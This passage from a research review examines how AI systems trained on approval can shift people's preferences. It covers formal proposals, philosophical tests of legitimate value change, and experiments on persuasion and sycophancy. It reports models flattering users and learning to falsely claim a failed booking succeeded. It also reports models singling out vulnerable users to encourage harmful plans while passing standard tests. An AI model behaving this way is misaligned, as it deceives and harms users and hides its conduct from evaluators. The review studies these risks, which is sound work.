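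Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. A system told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the reward itself. It loses that incentive if it is told to maximise the reward someone would have written if the system had never been turned on. For a vote, this means counting the ballots people would have cast without the system, which has the same drawbacks as the no-action baseline.

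They warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for democratic control, because fixing the electorate and the questions in advance protects a vote against steering but also stops the group from correcting a badly designed vote later.

### Ignoring gains that come through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to count an action's effects on the score except those that pass through people's preferences. They call preferences a delicate part of the world, meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating them. Let $Z$ be the course of people's preferences, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the course they would take if the system chose a default action $\bar a$. The system then chooses

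$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $U$ is the total score. The action has its real effect on everything else, but the calculation sets preferences to their default course. All of the campaign's benefit comes through preferences, so only the wasted period remains.

Developers can estimate the default course by simulating a default policy they trust, predicting how preferences usually evolve, or holding preferences at their present values. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are versions of this idea. Freezing a model of someone's preferences corresponds to holding preferences fixed, while Armstrong and colleagues' envelope corresponds to simulating a default policy.

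The system redoes the calculation from the actual situation at each decision, so it adapts to changes that have already happened. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 and the long way is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent takes the long way, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

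The drawback of this flexibility is that if the system accidentally converts the Y supporters, it treats their new preference as given and benefits from it. Although it has no incentive to convert them, it also has none to avoid doing so. Many small accidents could therefore add up, since each decision starts from the preferences people have after the last one.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be harmful. Their simulation of a recommender system breaks this condition, because its ten types of user become more interested in whatever topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they show people the same topics more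 often.

In the same simulation, they tested an earlier idea of moving recommender systems between groups of users so that no system stays to benefit from its own influence. Preferences drifted less at first but more later. Some of the incentive also remains, because each system eventually returns to the same users.

The calculation is difficult outside a simulation. Experiments can measure the total effect of showing people a different feed, but over more than one step they can't generally show how much of that effect came through changes in people's preferences. Developers also need a causal model of the situation and some way to observe what people think, and they have to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues let the system build users' loyalty but not exploit changes in their interests, and they acknowledge that such decisions are ethical.

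In Derek's case, whether the assistant has an incentive to change his preferences depends on how "incentive" is defined. If the assistant judges poetry by his present ambition, it pushes him into poetry but gains nothing from his later change of heart, so it has no incentive to control his preferences under Farquhar and colleagues' definition. It still has an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because every best policy changes his preferences.

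### Recent proposals and the missing theorem

Some recent work no longer tries to remove all influence. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system people interact with will shape what they want, so developers should measure and govern that influence. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and that people endorse on reflection. This would let a system help the voters learn about X, but somebody has to turn those standards into something a system can follow.

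Other papers describe the problem without solving it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which developers should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which they might ignore. It concludes that telling the two apart requires understanding why people's preferences changed, and that developers still lack methods for serving everyone as their preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants have the same problem, because they treat the preferences they currently infer for a user as a fixed target.

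There appears to be no impossibility theorem for groups whose preferences a system can change. Carroll and colleagues use counterexamples to show a flaw in each of eight objectives, but this doesn't rule out a ninth that works. They also study one person at a time and leave groups to future work. Kulkarni and Neth study groups, but their theorem describes which rewards agree with total utility and doesn't show that every rule must fail. The impossibility theorem about owners and users who select training data assumes that both have fixed preferences.

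Such a theorem might show that no rule can do three things at once: avoid rewarding the campaign, follow voters who change their minds unaided, and respect those who change their minds because of an honest answer from the system. Anyone trying to prove it, or to find a rule that does all three, would first have to define how an honest answer differs from a campaign.

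## Telling legitimate change from manipulation

A rule against all influence would also forbid teaching and therapy, so developers need a way to tell acceptable changes from manipulation. Philosophers have studied the closely related problem of how to make a choice that will change one's own values.

### One person as a group of selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) considers someone deciding whether to adopt a child. This person now values time with friends most, but as a parent would probably value time with the child more. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole group, so it should also count the other selves' values.

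If $U_i(h)$ is the utility that the self at time $i$ assigns to a whole life $h$, the person should act on a weighted average:

$$U(h)=\sum_i \alpha_i(h)\,U_i(h), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i(h)=1$$

The present self alone supplies the probabilities. All the selves want accurate beliefs, so none can object to its best estimates, though they could object if it considered only its own wishes. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the inputs are numerical utilities, but someone still has to put different selves' utilities on a common scale.

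Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights $\alpha_i$. There is something like a moral duty to give every self some weight, unless its values are abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more weight, and so may a future self whom the decision affects especially strongly. Otherwise people are free to favour the selves they feel closest to. Equal weights are also allowed, but they can leave the present self alienated from its own decisions.

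*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) uses this rule to judge when a government may steer people's choices. Suppose someone rates a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. If they give their present ratings three-quarters of the weight and their later ratings one-quarter, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, and staying child-free is worth 12. Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate if the person's weighted utilities favour it both before and after, so a nudge towards adoption is legitimate.

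The weights matter because requiring only approval at both times can go wrong. Suppose someone else rates parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but as a parent would rate them at 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood at both times, yet would value their life far less after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood is worth 99 and staying child-free is worth 120, so the nudge fails the test.

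The first example is less reassuring. The future parent rates adoption so highly that it wins if that parent has more than one-thirtieth of the weight. A system that could make people wildly enthusiastic about something might therefore pass the test even if their present selves gave those future selves little weight.

### How selves differ from voters

A person's choice can create a future self who supports it, whereas the result of an ordinary election doesn't determine who the voters are. Adopting a child, for example, creates a parental self who would not otherwise exist.

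Choices can also change the number of selves. Suppose a short life has ten selves who each rate it at 10, while a longer life has ten selves who rate it at 10 and five more who rate it at 6. With equal weights, the longer life averages 8.7, so the rule ranks the shorter life higher even if the extra years are good. Pettigrew acknowledges that making the weights add up to 1 may be implausible here, for the same reason that it is implausible to judge a population by its average welfare.

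Another difference is that the present self sets the weights alone and, in Pettigrew's view, doesn't have to consider what weights the other selves would have chosen. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating a person as a collection of moments at all, because this ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person.

### Alice and her assistant

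In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to enforce her goal of eating healthily, but the assistant soothes her into giving it up. This example can be used to compare tests of legitimacy.

Ordering a burger may not mean that Alice's values have changed. Pettigrew argues that a person who gives in to temptation often keeps the same values but fails to act on them. Refusing the burger would then serve what Alice still values. The case is harder if the assistant has changed her values.

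Suppose a committed Alice and a relaxed Alice rate four ways the assistant could behave over the next year:

| Assistant's behaviour | Committed Alice | Relaxed Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Encouraging her diet | 8 | 3 |
| Soothing her worries | 1 | 9 |
| Suggesting healthy food she enjoys | 6 | 6 |

Under Pettigrew's rule, encouragement scores 8 if it keeps Alice committed. Soothing turns her into the relaxed Alice and scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, so it fails. But if the assistant could make the relaxed Alice rate soothing at 40, soothing would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 40 = 10.75 and pass.

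### What a better-informed Alice would want

One test is whether Alice would approve of the change if she had all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 to rely on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be.

The best argument for this test is that it separates correcting a mistake from exploiting one. A better-informed Alice would object if the assistant soothed her by falsely telling her that her condition is harmless, but she would be glad to learn from it that she had misread her diagnosis and that the diet did nothing for her.

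But the committed Alice may want a long life and the relaxed Alice a pleasant one, even when both know all the medical facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think relying on informed preferences can work when preferences change through learning, but not when the values themselves change, because neither set of values is then better informed than the other.

The test also requires a theory of what counts as a mistake. Pettigrew discusses a worker who could raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 but cares little about the distant future. Whether the idealised worker would approve of a nudge to save more depends on whether that attitude is irrational, and theorists disagree about that.

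We also can't put Alice in the ideal state and ask her. Carroll and colleagues note that one philosopher's version of the ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Inferring her answer from her behaviour is difficult too, because the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that even favouring simple explanations can't rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

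### What Alice wants to want

People also have preferences about their preferences. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness and sees little point in joking, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Spending time with a light-hearted friend would probably lead him to do so. This change would be legitimate under a second test because it gives him preferences he already wants to have.

Under this test, teaching and therapy can be acceptable, since students and patients often ask for help in changing. The test also gives weight to Alice's original request. She asked the assistant to refuse her later orders because she didn't want to become someone who had given up on the goal. Carroll and colleagues say their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting a person's reward function also rate changes from one reward function to another.

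But the assistant can change these higher-level preferences too. It could soothe Alice until she was glad to have stopped worrying about her health. Pettigrew notes a similar problem with the view that people are autonomous if, on reflection, they endorse their goals and how they came to have them. Someone the government nudged into parenthood may later endorse both their new goals and the nudge.

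Counting only Alice's initial preferences would avoid this problem but bring back lock-in. Someone raised to want to be obedient would then have grounds to object to any education that led them to question obedience.

Pettigrew's own objection to such nudges is that a government abuses its power when it shapes its citizens' goals, even if they approve afterwards. Putting party propaganda in schools would be a similar abuse. Pettigrew suggests that the objection may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life, which could include a company whose assistant advises millions of people.

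### What every possible Alice would accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require deciding which Alice is right. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

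Among the policies that pass, the system should choose one such that no other passing policy is better for one state without being worse for another.

In the table, only doing nothing and suggesting healthy food that Alice enjoys are unambiguously desirable, and the food suggestion is better for both Alices. Soothing fails because the committed Alice rates it at 1. The test therefore allows useful influence while ensuring that no possible Alice expects to be worse off than she would be without the assistant.

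But encouragement fails the test too, because the relaxed Alice rates it at 3. The assistant is therefore not allowed to give Alice the help she asked for, even if the relaxed Alice would exist only because of the manipulation the test is meant to prevent. A more persuasive system can create more versions of a person, and each version can veto what the system does.

Doing nothing always passes the test, and is often the only option that does. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues find that the only action that passes is to leave him alone. Kanwal and Tran expect the same result in many real settings. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

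### How the change came about

A fourth test is based on the process instead of the result. In *Premise one*, the first in a series of essays on the subject, the researcher Nora Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. Her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes.

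For Ammann, whether a preference change is legitimate depends largely on whether people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Suppose two people come to love jazz, one because they chose to go to concerts and the other because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on them. They end up with the same taste, but only the first change is clearly legitimate.

The main advantage of this test is that it doesn't rely on either the old values or the new ones to judge the change. If the assistant quietly steers every conversation towards reassurance, Alice can't redirect the process because she doesn't know about it. If it tells her that the diet seems to be making her miserable, and she thinks it over and drops the goal, the change is legitimate, and the assistant would be wrong to hold her to her original instructions.

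Cases are hardest when a person agrees to every step. Alice could close the app at any time, but each reassuring conversation might make her slightly less inclined to. For similar reasons, Ammann regards a recommender system that gradually gives someone a passion for jazz as a borderline case.

Some acceptable changes also involve little self-direction. Children, for example, don't choose most of their upbringing. Pettigrew describes an atheist who converts after Michelangelo's *Pietà* unexpectedly moves her, and treats this as a genuine change that she may act on. Ammann offers self-direction only as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education.

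### Norms people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role rather than people's preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. An AI tutor would follow the norms of good tutoring, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

People who disagree about how to live may still agree on such norms. Alice's neighbours might disagree about whether her diet is sensible or joyless, but they could all accept that an assistant shouldn't wear down a user's health goal to raise its own satisfaction score, and that a tutor may change a student's tastes. Different systems could follow different norms, so society wouldn't need to combine everyone's preferences into a single objective.

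This would change what developers ask annotators. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current training mixes up judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. An annotator might enjoy the soothing answer more and still say, if asked, that it ignores what Alice wanted help with.

AI systems could also influence which norms people agree on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise that people form their preferences partly in response to the values and norms around them. If assistants soothed millions of users, those users would later help to decide whether soothing is acceptable. A system scored on obeying whatever norms were in force could gain by making people more permissive. Fixing the norms in advance would prevent this, but it would also lock them in.

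Public negotiation offers some protection. It can include people who don't use the system, and it makes attempts at influence easier to notice than in private conversations. But an agreement has little authority if one party manipulated the others into it, so the negotiators would still need a way to recognise manipulation.

### Steering how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran, who would govern influence instead of removing it, call their approach Constructive Alignment. The system estimates what would improve a person's well-being over time and pursues it within five constraints:

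- **Inner coherence:** the system limits conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person has little regret when looking back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences stay close to the course they would have taken under a chosen baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow.
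- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from telling Alice that a serious condition is harmless, but it might not stop the assistant from repeatedly making accurate, carefully selected remarks about how stressful diets are.

One objection is that the proposal permits the influence it is supposed to control. Soothing Alice could even help the assistant satisfy two of the constraints, coherence and reflective endorsement. Once she stops caring about her health, that value no longer conflicts with her appetite, so her preferences are more coherent. Reflective endorsement uses the preferences she has at the end, and by then she has no regrets. Final-preference scoring has the same weakness.

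Much of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence. Let $\pi_0$ be the baseline policy and $d$ a measure of the distance between two preference states. Kanwal and Tran require

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

and also limit each term in the sum. The formula compares average preferences, so a system that was equally likely to push Alice towards either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged and pass. It also penalises good changes that last. A shift of size 1 that persists for 100 periods uses up 100 units of the budget $B$, whether it is a love of reading or an addiction.

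A different baseline can fix the second problem. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor, whose students would also change. But choosing that baseline means deciding in advance that the tutor's influence is acceptable. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that their constraints embody moral choices. They argue that designers already make such choices implicitly, and that stating them formally lets others examine them. Such examination would help Alice only if someone other than the assistant's developer could reject the baseline or lower the budget.

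## Evidence that systems trained on approval change people

A system can have a reason to change people's preferences without ever doing so. Evidence about real systems bears on three separate claims:

- Training on approval teaches a model to please or persuade whoever judges it.
- Language models shift the opinions of people who talk to them.
- A system shifts people's preferences because the new ones are easier to satisfy.

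Experiments and one well-documented incident support the claim about pleasing judges. Experiments also show large shifts in opinion, but mostly in conversations that researchers paid people to have. The evidence for the claim about making people easier to satisfy still comes mainly from simulations.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

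One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

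Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the company judged such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of approval it had just added to training. A model that has learned to earn approval through flattery will do well in these trials.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The incident also doesn't show whether the flattery changed any user's views.

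### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Take a prompt that reveals such a belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. If training reaches the ideal policy $\pi^*$ for a reward $r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

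Agreement therefore rises exactly when endorsing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. If the starting model endorses the belief 30% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one, training raises the rate to 41% with $\beta=1$ and 84% with $\beta=5$.

If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap in reward between endorsing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the endorsing answer. This gap can be negative even if they prefer the endorsing answer in most comparisons. Suppose that annotators pick the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the other tenth, where the correction is especially good. They then pick endorsing answers in 54% of all comparisons, yet corrections have the higher average reward.

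Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score answers that endorse a user's mistake higher than answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a user's unfounded challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

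All these prompts had a correct answer, so the figures provide little evidence about flattery on matters of taste or politics. Shapira and colleagues also measured the scores on answers the model wrote after being told which kind to write, and answers written without that instruction might score differently.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the 30% example, a penalty of half a point would return agreement to 30%, but no lower. Developers would need to reliably detect both false beliefs and answers that endorse them. The researchers also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, as happens with thumbs ratings.

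### Training on simulated users

Some ways of earning approval do more harm than flattery does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They retrained the model on the ratings after each round of conversations.

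Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users rewarded support for taking drugs or stealing, the model learned to encourage them. In another test, the model tried to book a ticket for the user with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Some users might not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users vulnerable to this kind of exploitation. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original.

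Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy test, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

The researchers decided which answers the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't measure how many real people would. It shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward such answers. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and co-authors that used human evaluators, in which RLHF taught models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

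### How far a conversation moves opinion

In the main persuasion experiments, researchers tell a language model to change someone's mind. These experiments measure how well models can persuade when told to, but they don't test whether training on approval would lead models to try.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved them by about 12 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

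The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. Optimisation can therefore increase persuasion, much as it can increase approval. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

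Newer models have outperformed skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinions by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters moved them by 8. The advantage came from volume, since a model limited to human typing speed and message length did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

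Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of these participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, a model increased the share of a £1 bonus that people donated to charity by 21 percentage points. About four and a half months later, the model had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

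People's actions and opinions can also change independently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total. In the second, talking to a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The model seems mainly to have got them to act on a preference they already had. A system that infers preferences from behaviour could mistake this for a change in what they want.

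The opinion ratings have a similar limitation. Someone who learns that a policy costs less than they thought may support it without changing their values. Because persuasion in these experiments depended so much on factual claims, much of the effect may be on beliefs rather than values.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People don't normally use chatbots to debate policy. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

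The covert eight-week campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21.

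One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

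Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. In a further test, Velez and colleagues used a reward model as a proxy for users' preferences to score replies to the same messages under the covert instruction and under an openly persuasive one. The covert replies scored higher. Training on approval may therefore make a model less likely to argue openly against its users. The GPT-4o update and the sycophancy experiments suggest that such training more often rewards agreement, which is more likely to entrench people's views than to reverse them.

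The result doesn't set an upper limit on covert persuasion. The researchers kept the chatbot restrained and gave it instructions instead of training it to persuade. They also studied only one issue, and the participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

### Changing people to make them easier to satisfy

To establish that training on approval leads a system to change people, a study has to show that people's preferences changed, that the change raised the system's score, and that the system learned to cause the change because it raised the score. Persuasion experiments can't show the last part, because the researchers give the system its goal.

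Researchers studying recommender systems raised the issue before chatbots became common. Carroll and co-authors studied it with simulations in 2022, and Williams and colleagues cite that work as evidence that recommenders can develop an incentive to influence their users. Researchers can use a simulation to test whether a system acts on such an incentive, but they decide how easily the simulated users change.

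The closest test with a language model is one of Williams and colleagues' experiments. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave the model higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which led many more users to go ahead and raised its later ratings. But Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and the conversations were too short to show a lasting change in what users wanted.

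In theory, a system should gain more from influencing people when it is trained over longer horizons. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence for or against the theory.

The incentive also depends on how long influence lasts. In the five-voter example, the campaign is worthwhile only if the converts stay converted for at least two periods. The theorem about long horizons assumes that influence is permanent. If influence fades as quickly as most of the effect did in the persuasion experiments, a system would have to keep repeating its campaign, and a longer horizon would help it much less.

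*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a real platform, where the feedback is closer to what recommenders receive. The experiment studied a temporary campaign that was part of a content moderation effort. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. But the experiment measured engagement rather than preferences, so the recommender may have discovered interests that users already had. The paper raises this possibility when it suggests using such campaigns to identify latent preferences.

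### Feedback loops without an incentive

A system can also narrow people's views without gaining anything from it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which a language model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back, and the users take the repetition as independent confirmation. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, which is broader than a system holding people to their earlier preferences.

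In their mathematical model, one language model talks to $N-1$ users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The language model gives each user's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the language model's opinion a weight of $\lambda_2$. Users also keep making observations of their own. The group fails to converge on the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left-hand side is 4. The weight of old opinions then quadruples each time they pass from the users to the language model and back, while new observations add weight only at a steady rate, so early errors persist indefinitely.

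The theorem doesn't give the size of the final error. If users' early errors are independent, the group locks in something like the average of their early beliefs, which may be close to the truth. The condition for lock-in is also harder to meet than having millions of users might suggest. If the language model treats the whole crowd as one opinion, so that $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$, lock-in requires $\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, meaning that users trust the language model more than themselves.

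Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies started with different opinions on each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority" whose views came from the group. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the same model played every person and the authority, and the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, so real people might not converge in the same way.

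For evidence from real users, the study analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, who were tracked individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

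The measure is based on what people wrote to a chatbot, which may differ from what they believed. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why variety dropped at the updates, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that liberal and conservative comments on Reddit moved further apart politically after ChatGPT's release, while hostility between the two sides declined. But if people used ChatGPT to help write their comments, the wording could have changed without their opinions changing.

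All of these loops can occur even if changing people doesn't improve the system's score. The language model in Qiu and colleagues' theory only pools opinions and repeats them. Distinguishing such drift from influence that a system has learned because it raises its ratings would require a randomised experiment. One group could use a system trained to maximise its ratings over many conversations, and another could use a system trained to maximise only its next rating. The researchers would then compare what people in each group want, using questions that don't affect either system's score.
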